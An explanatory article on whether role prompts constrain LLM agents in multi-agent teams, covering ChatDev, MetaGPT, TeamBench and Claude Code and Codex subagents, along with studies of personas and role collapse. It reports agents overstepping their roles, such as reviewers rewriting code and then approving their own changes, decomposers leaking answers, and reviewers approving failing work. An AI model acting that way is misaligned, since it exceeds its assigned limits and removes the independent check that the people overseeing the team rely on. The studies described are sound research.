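# Do assigned roles constrain what AI agents in a team do?

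## How agents in a team are given roles

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of AI agents that work on one task by exchanging text. Designers usually make such a team from copies of a single model and give each copy a role, such as planning the work, carrying it out, or reviewing the result. The role is set by a role prompt, typically a few sentences at the start of the text the copy receives, which states the agent's job and what it must leave to others. People who deploy these teams rely on agents to keep to their roles. For example, they expect a reviewer to check the code and leave the repairs to another agent. The role prompt may produce that behaviour, or the agent may do whatever the model would have done without it. Most of the experiments on this question date from 2025 and 2026, and many of them used small or older models.

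### Agents, context and shared history

A language model takes in text and returns a continuation. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. If the model's message contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to open, the program carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software and data tasks for agent teams, describes every role in its teams as "a tool-calling loop". Researchers call the record of a run a trajectory. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of a trajectory into an observation, a thought and an action.

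A model's context is the text it receives at each call. An agent's only information about its task comes from this text and from what training stored in the model's weights. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so any systematic difference between a planner and a reviewer has to come from their contexts or from the tools the program offers them.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists what turns several agents into an organisation: the agents, the order in which they act, a graph of who can send messages to whom, a policy on who sees which text, and a "role contract" for each agent. The contract contains duties (the planner must break the problem down) and prohibitions (the planner must not state a final answer). According to the paper, the prohibitions make this a division of labour. Agents with duties but no prohibitions could each solve the same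 problem separately.

In the simplest arrangement, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each reads a shared transcript and adds its message to it. Yang and colleagues ran teams like this on competition mathematics, with up to six passes through planner, executor and reviewer per problem. For comparison, they also ran a team that kept the three agents, the turn order and the transcript but removed the role prompts. All three copies of the model received the same opening: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." This was followed by the problem, the transcript, the agent's place in the order and a request for its current best answer.

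### A coding task, step by step

A worked example in TeamBench shows the planner, executor and reviewer pattern (Kim and colleagues call the reviewer a Verifier). The task is to repair a software project written in Python, Go and JavaScript that no longer builds because the tools for each language look for files in different places. The project folder contains three plausible layouts, and only the written specification identifies the correct one.

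The planner receives the full specification and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before everything else in its context. Under this prompt, it should understand the requirements, break the goal into steps and point out constraints that the executor might miss. It cannot run commands or change files, and it must send its plan as a message. In this case, its plan names the correct layout.

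The executor receives the planner's message, access to the project files, and a short brief instead of the specification. Its prompt directs it to follow the planner's instructions carefully and ask when something is unclear. It returns edited files, test logs and a message that the work is ready.

The reviewer has read-only access to the specification, the files and the logs. It is instructed to check every requirement, send feedback if something is missing, and record a "pass" only when all requirements hold. It cannot run tests itself, so it has to rely on the executor's logs. It returns its verdict in a small sign-off file.

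In this run the reviewer rejected two attempts that had broken the build, and the team finished with a full score of 1.00. A single agent with access to everything scored 0.45 after spending most of its turns on the wrong part of the build, and an agent without the specification scored 0.10. Kim and colleagues chose this case to show a team at its best. They also present a less favorable case, involving a bug in the web framework Django. The reviewer asked for an overly defensive safeguard, the executor over-corrected, and the change broke one of the original tests. The full team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the same team without a reviewer.

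Handing work from one role to another also loses information. Across 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical terms in the specification, while the executor's commands and their outputs contained 24%. The 24% is a lower bound on how much of the specification reached the executor's work, since an executor can act on a requirement without repeating its wording.

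### The first role-based frameworks

The pattern dates from 2023, when the CAMEL framework put two agents into conversation. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which reused CAMEL's prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo, describes the procedure. A human assigns two suitable roles, and another agent may make the task more specific. A "user" agent then hands out pieces of work that an "assistant" agent completes.

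*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated software company. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists the company's seven job titles as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. Work passes through design, coding and testing, and in each subtask one agent gives instructions and another responds until they agree on a solution. Only that solution moves on to the next phase, because a model's context has a maximum length. Qian and colleagues report that when agents merely exchange replies, failures arise such as "role flipping", repeated instructions and fake answers. They adopted CAMEL's style of prompt to prevent role flipping.

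In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) set up a company of agents with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer, each with a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. The researchers distrusted chat between agents, so the agents publish structured documents to a shared pool, and each one picks out those relevant to its role. *AutoGen* (2023) is a more general toolkit for building applications from conversations between agents. By 2024, conferences had accepted papers on all four frameworks.

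The designers gave several reasons for roles. Hong and colleagues argued that clear specialisation breaks complex work into smaller tasks, and that agents with distinct expertise can verify one another's intermediate results. Qian and colleagues added that a chain of small subtasks lets a person inspect intermediate solutions and find where a problem arose.

The early results support these reasons only loosely. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems in two standard sets of short programming exercises. Qian and colleagues scored ChatDev at 0.40 and MetaGPT at 0.15 on their own composite measure of software quality. Both comparisons are between whole systems, including their document formats, memory schemes and retry rules, so neither isolates the effect of the role text. Hong and colleagues also found that checking by role was not enough. Their first versions overlooked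 errors during review, so they had the engineer write and run tests, with up to three retries. That change alone added 5.4 percentage points on one of the two exercise sets.

### Roles in current products

Commercial coding tools now assign roles in the same way. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic defines a subagent as a text file. The header holds a name, a description and optional settings, and the body becomes the system prompt that "guides the subagent's behavior". The main agent reads the descriptions to decide when to delegate. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, so the agents do not share a transcript, unlike those in the mathematics teams of Yang and colleagues. Anthropic lists restricting a subagent's tools as the way to "enforce constraints". In a short example from October 2025, Anthropic told a code reviewer that it was a senior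 reviewer and should attend to quality, security and best practices. The prompt contains no prohibitions, so only the reviewer's list of tools or what the model has learned about reviewers can keep it from doing the programmer's work.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a nearly identical scheme. Each custom agent must have a name, a description and "developer instructions", according to OpenAI's 2026 documentation, *Subagents*. In one sample team, an explorer should "stay in exploration mode" and avoid proposing fixes unless asked, while a reviewer should "review code like an owner". OpenAI recommends narrow jobs and instructions that keep an agent "from drifting into adjacent work". The built-in agents, which OpenAI called "roles" in April 2026, include a "default" and a "worker". Willison (2026), an experienced user, wrote in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* on the day of general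 release that the difference between the two was unclear to him.

### Team roles and message roles

An agent's role in a team is its job. Chat software also uses the word "role" for a message's source. A chat model receives its context as a sequence of messages, each tagged with a message role that shows whether it came from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. These tags are part of the text format, so even an agent with no teammates has message roles.

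An agent's job description is easy to confuse with the role tag on a message because designers deliver the description in a tagged message. ChatDev and Claude Code both assign roles in the system message. In Codex, the role text corresponds to a "developer" tag, according to the third-party guide *Codex CLI Subagents* (2026). CAMEL's two agents take their titles, user and assistant, from the message format.

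The role tag on a message can affect behaviour by itself. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026) showed a single agent exactly the same false claim under different role tags. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. An experimenter who rewrites a role and also moves it from a user message to the system message therefore cannot attribute the whole effect to the new job description.

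### Rules that prevent and rules that punish

Well before language models could follow instructions, computer scientists who studied artificial organisations asked how to make rules binding. In the early 2000s they designed "electronic institutions", software environments with explicit norms that are kept outside the participating programs. Yang and colleagues cite a 2007 paper from this literature, by Davide Grossi, Huib Aldewereld and Frank Dignum, for a distinction between two ways of upholding a norm. A regimented norm makes violation impossible. For example, auction software may accept no bids after closing time. If the norm is sanctioned instead, the software accepts the late bid and the bidder pays a fine.

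A role prompt neither blocks a forbidden action nor penalizes it. Yang and colleagues call it "the degenerate case", a set of duties and prohibitions in prose "with nothing to make them bind". For example, one of OpenAI's sample agents has the job of reproducing a fault in a web browser. Its instructions include the line "Do not edit application code", but its settings give it write access to the project folder, so it can edit the code anyway. The explorer in OpenAI's other sample team runs in read-only mode, so it can't edit files whatever its prompt contains. Kim and colleagues also used file permissions to enforce each role in TeamBench, which allowed them to keep their prompts short.

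A role prompt can still change an agent's behaviour a great deal without enforcement, because developers train models to follow instructions. But it only influences the agent, and the size of that influence has to be measured case by case. Sanctions are an awkward fit for these agents. A fine deters someone who expects it and minds paying, whereas a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a run, so a threatened penalty can act only as one more sentence in the context. Penalties during training, by contrast, change the weights.

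### Graders and model judges

To measure that influence, researchers must decide, over thousands of trajectories, whether the work was right and who did it. To check whether it was right, they prefer a grader, which is a test or reference answer independent of the team. TeamBench's graders are scripts that run a list of checks on the finished files and give the same result every time. A model judge is a language model that reads the work or the transcript and assigns a label or a score. Some setups combine the two. In the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues, a language model was given the reference answer and decided whether an answer was right.

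The second question is hard to answer without a judge, since few scripts can tell a plan from a disagreement. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had a small OpenAI model sort passages of agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements. Because they were also studying another OpenAI model, they had a judge from a different family repeat the labelling, and found high agreement. Gao and colleagues compared a model's labels with a human coder's and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for broad categories of behaviour, against 0.87 between two humans, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their test used only 20 sentences, taken from research papers, which are tidier than raw logs.

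Judges can look much worse when there is a grader to compare them against. Kim and colleagues asked three compact models to label 285 runs as pass or fail. When the prompt included the grader's verdict, agreement among the three was 0.74 on a version of kappa for several raters. It fell to 0.07 when the verdict was removed, so the models had agreed largely because they had seen the verdict. Without it, Gemini-3 Flash passed 53% of the runs, while the grader had passed 14%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini matched the grader on 82% and 83% of runs, but a judge that always answered "fail" would have matched it on about 86%.

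A model acting as a judge bases its opinion on reading the code, without running it as a test would. The reviewer in a team has the same weakness because it is also a model reading another agent's work, and it often approves work that fails the tests.

Tests can also mislead when they check the wrong thing. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks and found that most of the gap between full teams and single agents came from the sign-off file that the reviewer writes at the end. Single agents often never wrote one, and the default grader failed them for it. Under that grader, full teams passed 35.4% of the time and single agents with the complete specification passed 15.9%. When runs with no other fault were counted as passes, as they are on TeamBench's own leaderboard, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The mistake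 could be found and corrected because a script's checks can be read one by one.

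## What it would mean for a role to constrain an agent

The claim that a role constrains an agent can mean three things. It can mean that the role prompt changes how the agent acts, that the role prevents the agent from doing what the role forbids, or that the role improves the team's results.

Each of these claims needs its own test, because any of them can hold without the others. A prompt can make a reviewer's comments sharper without stopping the reviewer from rewriting the code. Read-only access stops a planner from editing files, even if the planner would never have tried and the team's score doesn't change. A prompt that includes a good method for analysing data can raise the score without forbidding anything.

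### Shifting behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, use these probabilities to measure what a role prompt does. They run the same model on the same text twice, once with the role prompt and once with a neutral prompt that leaves the role out, and take the difference of the logarithms:

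u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role) − log p(v | h, neutral)

Here h is the text generated so far and v is a candidate for the next token. Suppose a reviewer has just described a bug, and the token that would begin a suggestion to the programmer has a probability of 0.30 under the role prompt and 0.10 under the neutral one. Then u = log(0.30/0.10) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. A positive u means that the role prompt made the token more likely, and e^u is the factor by which its probability increased, which is 3 in this example.

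Now suppose the probability of the token that would begin a block of corrected code, which the reviewer should not write, falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The token's u is about −2.30, a larger shift than the first, but the reviewer still has a one-in-fifty chance of starting to write code at that point. No prompt can reduce that chance to zero because, as Cao and colleagues note, the softmax function at the end of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero. This means u is always finite. Many programs discard unlikely tokens or always pick the most likely one, but these rules apply to all tokens alike, and the forbidden token may be the most likely one in another context.

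An act such as rewriting code can also begin with many different tokens, so a full test has to compare acts as well as tokens. Cao and colleagues compared acts using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. A "decomposer" agent received a question with supporting passages and had to split the question into simpler ones for a weaker "solver" agent. The role prompt included an instruction not to copy answers from the passages into these sub-questions. The answer appeared in 13% of the sub-questions written with the role prompt, compared with 21% under a neutral prompt. The role prompt therefore reduced copying by more than a third but did not come close to eliminating it.

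The choice of neutral prompt affects the result. In this test, both prompts began by telling the model it was a question decomposer, and the neutral one differed mainly in omitting the prohibition and its examples. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the prohibition, but not the effect of being a decomposer. For another agent, a "reader" that answers questions from retrieved passages, the neutral prompt was little more than "Answer the user's question", so the comparison measured the effect of the whole role. The values of u for the two agents are not directly comparable.

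Cao and colleagues call u the "role utility" and later build a training method on it. The name comes from a short proof that, among all possible distributions over the next token, the one the model produces under the role prompt maximises the expected value of u minus a penalty for moving away from the neutral distribution. This result holds for any two distributions that give every token some probability, as they acknowledge, so it is not evidence that the model has adopted the role as a goal.

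Role prompts also change what happens inside a model. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same subtasks with and without a role instruction and recorded their activations, the intermediate numbers a model uses to calculate its next token. The instruction shifted these numbers in a consistent direction. But when Qwen2.5-7B played the roles in ChatDev, the simulated software company, at least one agent did another role's work in 43% of tasks.

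### Bounding behaviour

To find out whether a role constrains an agent, a researcher has to define a violation and count how many occur in each run. The share of turns without a violation can be misleading. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking its role on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of 50 turns without a violation is 0.98^50, or about 36%. So about 64% of 50-turn runs would contain at least one violation, even though the agent keeps to its role on 98% of its turns. Reducing that 64% to 5% would require a chance per turn of about 0.1%.

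Real turns are not independent, because earlier messages stay in the context and some tasks lead to more violations than others. Violations therefore cluster in fewer runs than they would if they were scattered at random. The ChatDev figures in *Mind Your Own Role* fit this pattern. The model judge found 987 cases of overstepping across 1,200 tasks. Random scattering would have affected about 56% of the tasks, but only 43% were affected, with an average of almost two cases each. The share of affected runs matters more when a single violation can do serious harm, while the total is a better guide to wasted work.

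A test record with no violations can also mislead. An agent that breaks its role in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation. Test runs can therefore show that violations are rare, but not that they are impossible. To make a violation impossible, something other than the prompt has to block it, as read-only file access blocks an edit.

### Improving results

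In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang and colleagues define a part of an organisation as "load-bearing" if removing or altering it reproducibly lowers performance while the number of model calls and the available information stay the same. Testing roles this way means deleting the role prompts and keeping everything else the same.

The condition on calls is needed because more calls alone can raise a score. Comparing a planner, executor and reviewer with a single agent that gets one attempt would mix the effect of the roles with the effect of two more chances to solve the problem.

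The condition on information is easier to break by accident. Programs often insert test results or an evaluator's comments into a slot in the role prompt. If the experimenter deletes the prompt, the team loses that feedback too and does worse because it no longer learns what went wrong. The drop would then seem to come from removing the roles. Teams with equal access to feedback may still use it differently. If a cautious reviewer submits fewer answers and so receives less feedback, Yang and colleagues count that as an effect of the role. They also apply the test separately to a team's first answers and to its repair of wrong ones, since a role might help with one and hinder the other.

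Performance usually means accuracy, but designers can want other things from a role. If the decomposer includes answers in its sub-questions, accuracy may well go up. But as Cao and colleagues point out, the team can then no longer spread the work across cheaper solvers, nor can a person check the reasoning step by step. So a role that does nothing for accuracy can still be necessary for one of these purposes.

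Instructions can improve an agent's results without restricting it to one part of a team's work. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, write machine-learning programs for several datasets. On the one for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, adding an expert's written procedure raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, here out of 100) from 41.9 to 96.0. No other agent's work was off limits to the model. The researchers ran each version once, so the size of the gain needs confirming.

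Constraining an agent does not guarantee better results either. Yang and colleagues gave their planner a message format with no field for an answer, and the planner never stated a final answer in the first pass. But accuracy fell by about two percentage points with one model and did not change detectably with two others. These figures treat runs that failed because of badly formatted messages as wrong answers.

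### What a role can carry

Part of the confusion comes from the word "role" itself, which covers at least five different things that a designer can give an agent.

| What the role carries | Example | What happens if the agent goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| An identity | "You are a senior data scientist" | Usually nothing, since the line requires no particular act |
| A procedure | Check for missing values before choosing a model | The agent skips the step, and the run continues |
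| A prohibition | Do not state a final answer | The answer appears in the transcript, and the run continues |
| A tool or permission | Read-only access to the project files | The edit fails |
| A decision right | The team submits its answer when the reviewer approves | The agent can use the right badly, but no other agent can use it |

A persona gives an agent only an identity. In tests by Orogat and colleagues, adding any of four job titles barely changed the scores, while the written procedure did change them.

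Orogat and colleagues gave the model a tool that reported each column's data type and its number of distinct and missing values. When the model had no job title, adding the tool raised its F1 score from 37.3 to 62.0 on a WiFi dataset, barely changed it on the Yelp data, and lowered it from 35.0 to 25.6 on a third dataset. They conclude that the tool helped when the model lacked knowledge of the data, but not when it lacked a method.

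Giving an agent a tool also does not ensure that the agent uses it. In a travel-planning example from the same paper, GPT-4o-mini never called its search tool when the instructions offered it as an option, but did when they named the tool as the way to get prices. The newer Claude Opus 5 called it under both wordings. Withholding a tool is a firmer constraint, because the agent then cannot use it, however the instructions are worded.

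Whether an agent has a decision right depends on what the program does with its output. When a reviewer writes "approved", the program may end the run or only add the message to the transcript. Yang and colleagues had the program submit an answer in each cycle whether or not the reviewer approved, a change that comparing the role prompts would not reveal because they stayed the same. With one model, the share of wrong first answers that the team went on to correct rose from 20% to 61%.

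Most working roles combine several of these. The TeamBench reviewer has a procedure (check every requirement), a permission (read the files but not edit them) and a decision right (record the pass). If a team does better with such a reviewer, an experimenter has to remove the parts one at a time to find out which helped.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reviewer finds a bug, fixes it correctly and approves the result. It has overstepped its role under the rule that the model judge applied in *Mind Your Own Role*. An agent may discuss another role's work, evaluate it or suggest changes, but it may not do the work itself, and the judge had to ignore the quality of the output. In one of the paper's examples, a ChatDev reviewer lists its comments, as it should, but then adds "an updated version of the code".

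The rule can matter even when the fix works, because the reviewer then approves its own change. Kim and colleagues designed TeamBench so that no single agent could read the full requirements, change the files and certify the result. A reviewer that repairs code and then signs it off has done all three, and no second agent has looked at the final version. A team could reasonably accept that if it has a reliable grader at the end, but not if it depends on the reviewer for its only independent check.

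Suppose a planner solves the problem but withholds the answer. Whether it has kept to its role depends on whether the role prohibits stating an answer or working one out. In planning their experiment, Yang and colleagues predicted that a message format without an answer field would stop the planner from computing. The format only stopped it from giving an answer, so they had to change their check to whether the planner stated one. A model judge that read a sample of the planner's first passes found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them.

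A ban on stating the final answer can also fail to prevent a partial solution. One question used by Cao and colleagues was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer should have asked where Imperial is, then referred to the result by number. Instead, its second sub-question named Pecos County, which it had looked up in the passages. It never stated the final answer, but it had done part of the solver's job. If the role is meant to leave the solving to another agent, the ban has to cover intermediate results. Even then, an observer who reads only the messages cannot tell what the model worked out before writing them.

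A reviewer that approves correct work without reading it has neglected its duty, even though its verdict is right and it has done nobody else's work. It would have approved whatever the executor handed in. A count of oversteps would miss this failure because the reviewer broke no prohibition, and the rate of false acceptance would miss it because that rate covers only work that an independent check rejects.

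A better test is to change the material the agent should be reading and see whether its output changes. Cao and colleagues did this with their reader, which had to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The researchers swapped in a passage that placed Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that used the passage would now answer no. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, followed such altered passages 66% of the time with the role prompt and 58% with the neutral one. A reader that ignored the passages would have scored about 51%. The equivalent test for a reviewer is to plant a fault in good work and check whether the reviewer still approves it.

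### Is the team only one model relabelled?

Most teams consist of copies of a single model. This invites a more basic objection, that the roles are labels on one and the same thing. Step by step, the argument is:

1. All the agents run on the same weights, so each is the same function from a context to a set of probabilities for the next token.
2. The agents differ only in their contexts and tools.
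3. A single agent can receive the same contexts in the same order, with the same tools, if the program changes its instructions at each turn.
4. The same function with the same inputs gives every possible output the same probability.
5. A single agent can therefore do whatever the team does, and the roles are only names.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a formal version of the fourth step. It shows that, under three assumptions, a single agent that changes its prompt at each turn produces each possible transcript with the same probability as the team does. The assumptions are that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that the model either picks tokens by a fixed rule or uses the same random numbers in both set-ups. At every turn, the same model receives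 the same prompt and history in both set-ups, so transcripts that match up to that point also match after it.

The paper also tested the single agent against the team, using GPT-4o-mini. With workflows from the paper's own automatic design method, the two scored within one point of each other on six benchmarks. With workflows from an existing tool called AFlow, the single agent did slightly better on one set of programming exercises but scored 68.4 to the team's 72.1 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Unlike the single agent in the proof, the one in these runs kept the whole conversation in its context, including the earlier role prompts, and received each new role as a user message at the end. The experiment therefore shows similar scores, which is a weaker result than identical behaviour.

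Tran and Kiela (2026) go further in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, arguing that splitting up the work can lose information but never add any. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If M depends only on C, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that has C could always write the messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

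In their experiments, single agents and teams had the same token budget for reasoning. At 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two question sets, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly, and a team of a solver, a fact extractor, a skeptic and a second solver answered 36.5%. At 100 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason, the team scored higher.

A defender of roles can accept that the copies share one function and still reject the conclusion. In TeamBench, the executor never sees the full specification and the reviewer cannot edit the files. A program that reproduced this team with a single agent would have to remove the specification from the agent's context on some turns and take away its editing tools on others. The program would then be enforcing roles on that agent. The argument shows that a team does not need separately running copies, but not that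 the roles make no difference. If the single agent remembers everything it has read, its contexts differ from the team's, and the third step fails.

The information argument also depends on conditions that often fail. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models use long or noisy contexts poorly, and that the theorem does not rule out a team doing better when this happens. A short, relevant brief from a planner may be more useful to an executor than a long specification that it reads badly. Messages may also contain new information, as when an executor runs the tests and reports results that were in no agent's context. But a single agent with the same tool could have obtained those results too, so this benefit comes from the tool rather than the division of labour.

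The relabelling argument is thus strongest when roles are only text in a transcript that every agent can read. Hidden information, permissions and decision rights are much harder to dismiss, because they change what an agent can know or do, whatever model it runs on.

Assigning an agent the role of reviewer does not give it better judgement. If it runs on a copy of the executor's model, it has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it may overlook the mistakes that the executor is prone to make. A team can use different models for different roles, but the agents' views may still converge once they exchange messages. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that shared a model but had different personas and objectives scored the same items over five rounds. In most settings, the variance between their scores fell to about half its starting value or less. The same trend appeared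 in 16 teams that mixed models, so shared weights cannot be the only cause.

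## Job titles, personas and agents that all sound alike

Role prompts usually combine a persona with a list of duties. To find out what the persona contributes, a researcher has to assign it alone and see whether the agent's work changes.

### Job titles on data-science tasks

Orogat and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write prediction programs for five datasets. They tested job titles (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer), an expert's procedure, a tool that describes each column, and a plan that the model wrote for itself first. They also combined the plan, the procedure and the tool with each title.

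The table gives F1 scores for the four classification datasets. Only the runs in the "Job title alone" column had a title.

| Dataset | No role | Job title alone | Own plan | Expert's procedure | Data-profile tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 to 35.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0 to 65.8 | 65.0 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

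No title changed a score by more than half a point. On the WiFi data, all four titles produced the same precision, recall and F1 as no title, which suggests that the model wrote programs that behaved identically regardless of its title. The model's own plan made no difference either, so an extra reasoning step does not explain the gains from the expert's procedure. Those gains were large on three datasets and small on EU-IT. On the fifth dataset, where the model had to predict a number, the average error stayed at about 0.067 even with the procedure.

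The titles seemed to matter more once the model had the data-profile tool. On the WiFi data, F1 with the tool was 62.0 without a title and 78.6 with the title "researcher". On EU-IT, F1 ranged from 18.7 for an "engineer" to 32.7 for a "data analyst". Orogat and colleagues cite 78.6 as the tool's result on WiFi, although that run also used the "researcher" title. Each setting was run only once, so these differences could come from the titles or from chance.

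The F1 of 100 that every titled model achieved on Yelp with the expert's procedure also calls for caution, because star ratings are rarely so predictable. A column in the data may reveal the rating. Even so, results differ much more between titles and procedures than among titles. This finding comes from an older model working alone, and Orogat and colleagues note that models that follow instructions better may respond differently. They also acknowledge that titles can help route work, since another agent can read a title when choosing whom to ask.

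### Expert personas and accuracy

A title could still help in a discussion if it led copies of a model to approach a question differently. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested personas in groups of two to eight copies of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. The copies discussed exam questions for three rounds, and the first copy then gave the group's answer. The model wrote each copy a persona with a personality (such as "skeptical"), core beliefs and a field of expertise. The researchers removed these attributes one at a time and then all together.

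Removing persona attributes changed how accurate and consistent the groups' answers were. But with or without the personas, accuracy rose to a peak as agents joined and then declined, so assigning each new agent its own expertise did not prevent the decline.

The test was too coarse to rule out a small benefit. It used 17 questions from each of six subjects and asked each question three times, so one answer changed a subject's score by about two percentage points. In a related test on abstract algebra, four copies of Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.5% and eight scored 64.7%, a difference of only four answers out of 51.

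*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) tested three copies of Qwen2.5-14B on 100 school-level arithmetic problems, assigning them the roles of a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. When they answered without seeing one another's reasoning, their weighted vote was right on 84% of the problems. A majority vote over five answers from the ordinary model was right on 86%. Repeating a method on the same problems changed its score by one to three points, so the two-point difference is effectively a tie. The committee used about 28% less text, but it produced fewer and shorter pieces of reasoning, so the reduction may not be due to the roles.

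### Personas that describe conduct

Unlike a job title, which leaves open how its holder should behave, a list of personality traits can come close to an instruction. Keluskar and colleagues put such lists at the start of agents' system prompts. The hostile version gave each agent seven traits, including "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the friendly version gave it the opposite traits. Teams of three worked on software, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, all now old.

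The hostile persona changed how the agents talked. In the GPT-4o coding teams, acknowledgements of a colleague's contribution fell from 56% of the labelled acts to 7%, and disagreements rose from almost none to 45%.

Whether the results also changed depended on the task and the model. The table shows the average number of milestones a model judge credited to each team and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each cell gives the results for no persona, the hostile persona, and a more neutral wording of the hostile persona, in that order.

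| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | 0% throughout |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that hostility harms open-ended research and bargaining but does little harm to coding. They suggest that a program has to follow the rules of its language and meet its specification however rudely the agents writing it talk to each other, while a research proposal depends directly on the discussion.

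The evidence that coding is protected is weaker than the evidence of harm elsewhere. The coding experiment had only five tasks. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on milestones extended almost one standard deviation in one direction and three-quarters of one in the other, so the effect could be substantial. The paper also reports two baselines for DeepSeek's coding, 10.7 and 12.1, and calls the drop to 8.8 insignificant based on the lower one.

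The neutral wording controlled for the tone of the adjectives by describing the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and inclined to put efficiency before diplomacy. Disagreements almost disappeared, and GPT-4o's research teams recovered most of what they had lost, while Grok-3's and DeepSeek's barely recovered. Deals remained well below the baseline for all three models that ever reached one. So part of the original effect came from the hostile language, and the rest varied by model. But the control cannot fully separate the effect of tone from that of personality, because a candid and skeptical negotiator is also less selfish than the original one.

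The hostile persona had a different effect from a ban on accepting offers, even though both eliminated nearly all deals. To test whether an "uncooperative" negotiator was just obeying an implied order to refuse, the researchers told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Under that order, GPT-4o moved away from its opening price in 63% of negotiations, compared with 90% under the hostile persona and 95% with no persona. Claude never moved under the order, but did in 36% of negotiations under the hostile persona.

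The friendly persona raised the deal rate from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude. It had little effect on how coding teams talked, perhaps because developers already train these models to be agreeable. Two other traits tested in coding, conscientiousness and openness, had no significant effect on milestones.

A designer might want one disagreeable agent to stop a team from settling too early on a bad idea. Keluskar and colleagues ran a pilot with a single hostile agent among ordinary ones. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones when the hostile agent came first in the order, but 4.2 when it came second. Grok-3's coding teams reached 7.1 milestones with a hostile agent in second place, fewer than the 10.9 they reached when every agent was hostile. The researchers recommend giving the hostile agent the lead position, but DeepSeek's research teams did better with it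 in second place, and no placement brought them up to the baseline.

### Different roles, similar content

Role collapse occurs when agents with different roles do the same work or produce much the same content. Agents can end up doing the same work when a team's roles are deleted and every agent starts giving answers. Similar content is harder to detect, because two agents can use different words for the same idea.

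Researchers usually use embeddings to measure how similar the agents' texts are. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as if they were arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Patel applied this measure to the reasoning of the solver, verifier and expert. The cosine similarity between pairs of agents averaged 0.888 over the 100 arithmetic problems. Patel also calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of arrows covers. For three texts, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 3 if they are unrelated. The committee's effective rank was 2.17, which Patel takes to mean that three agents supply about as much evidence as two.

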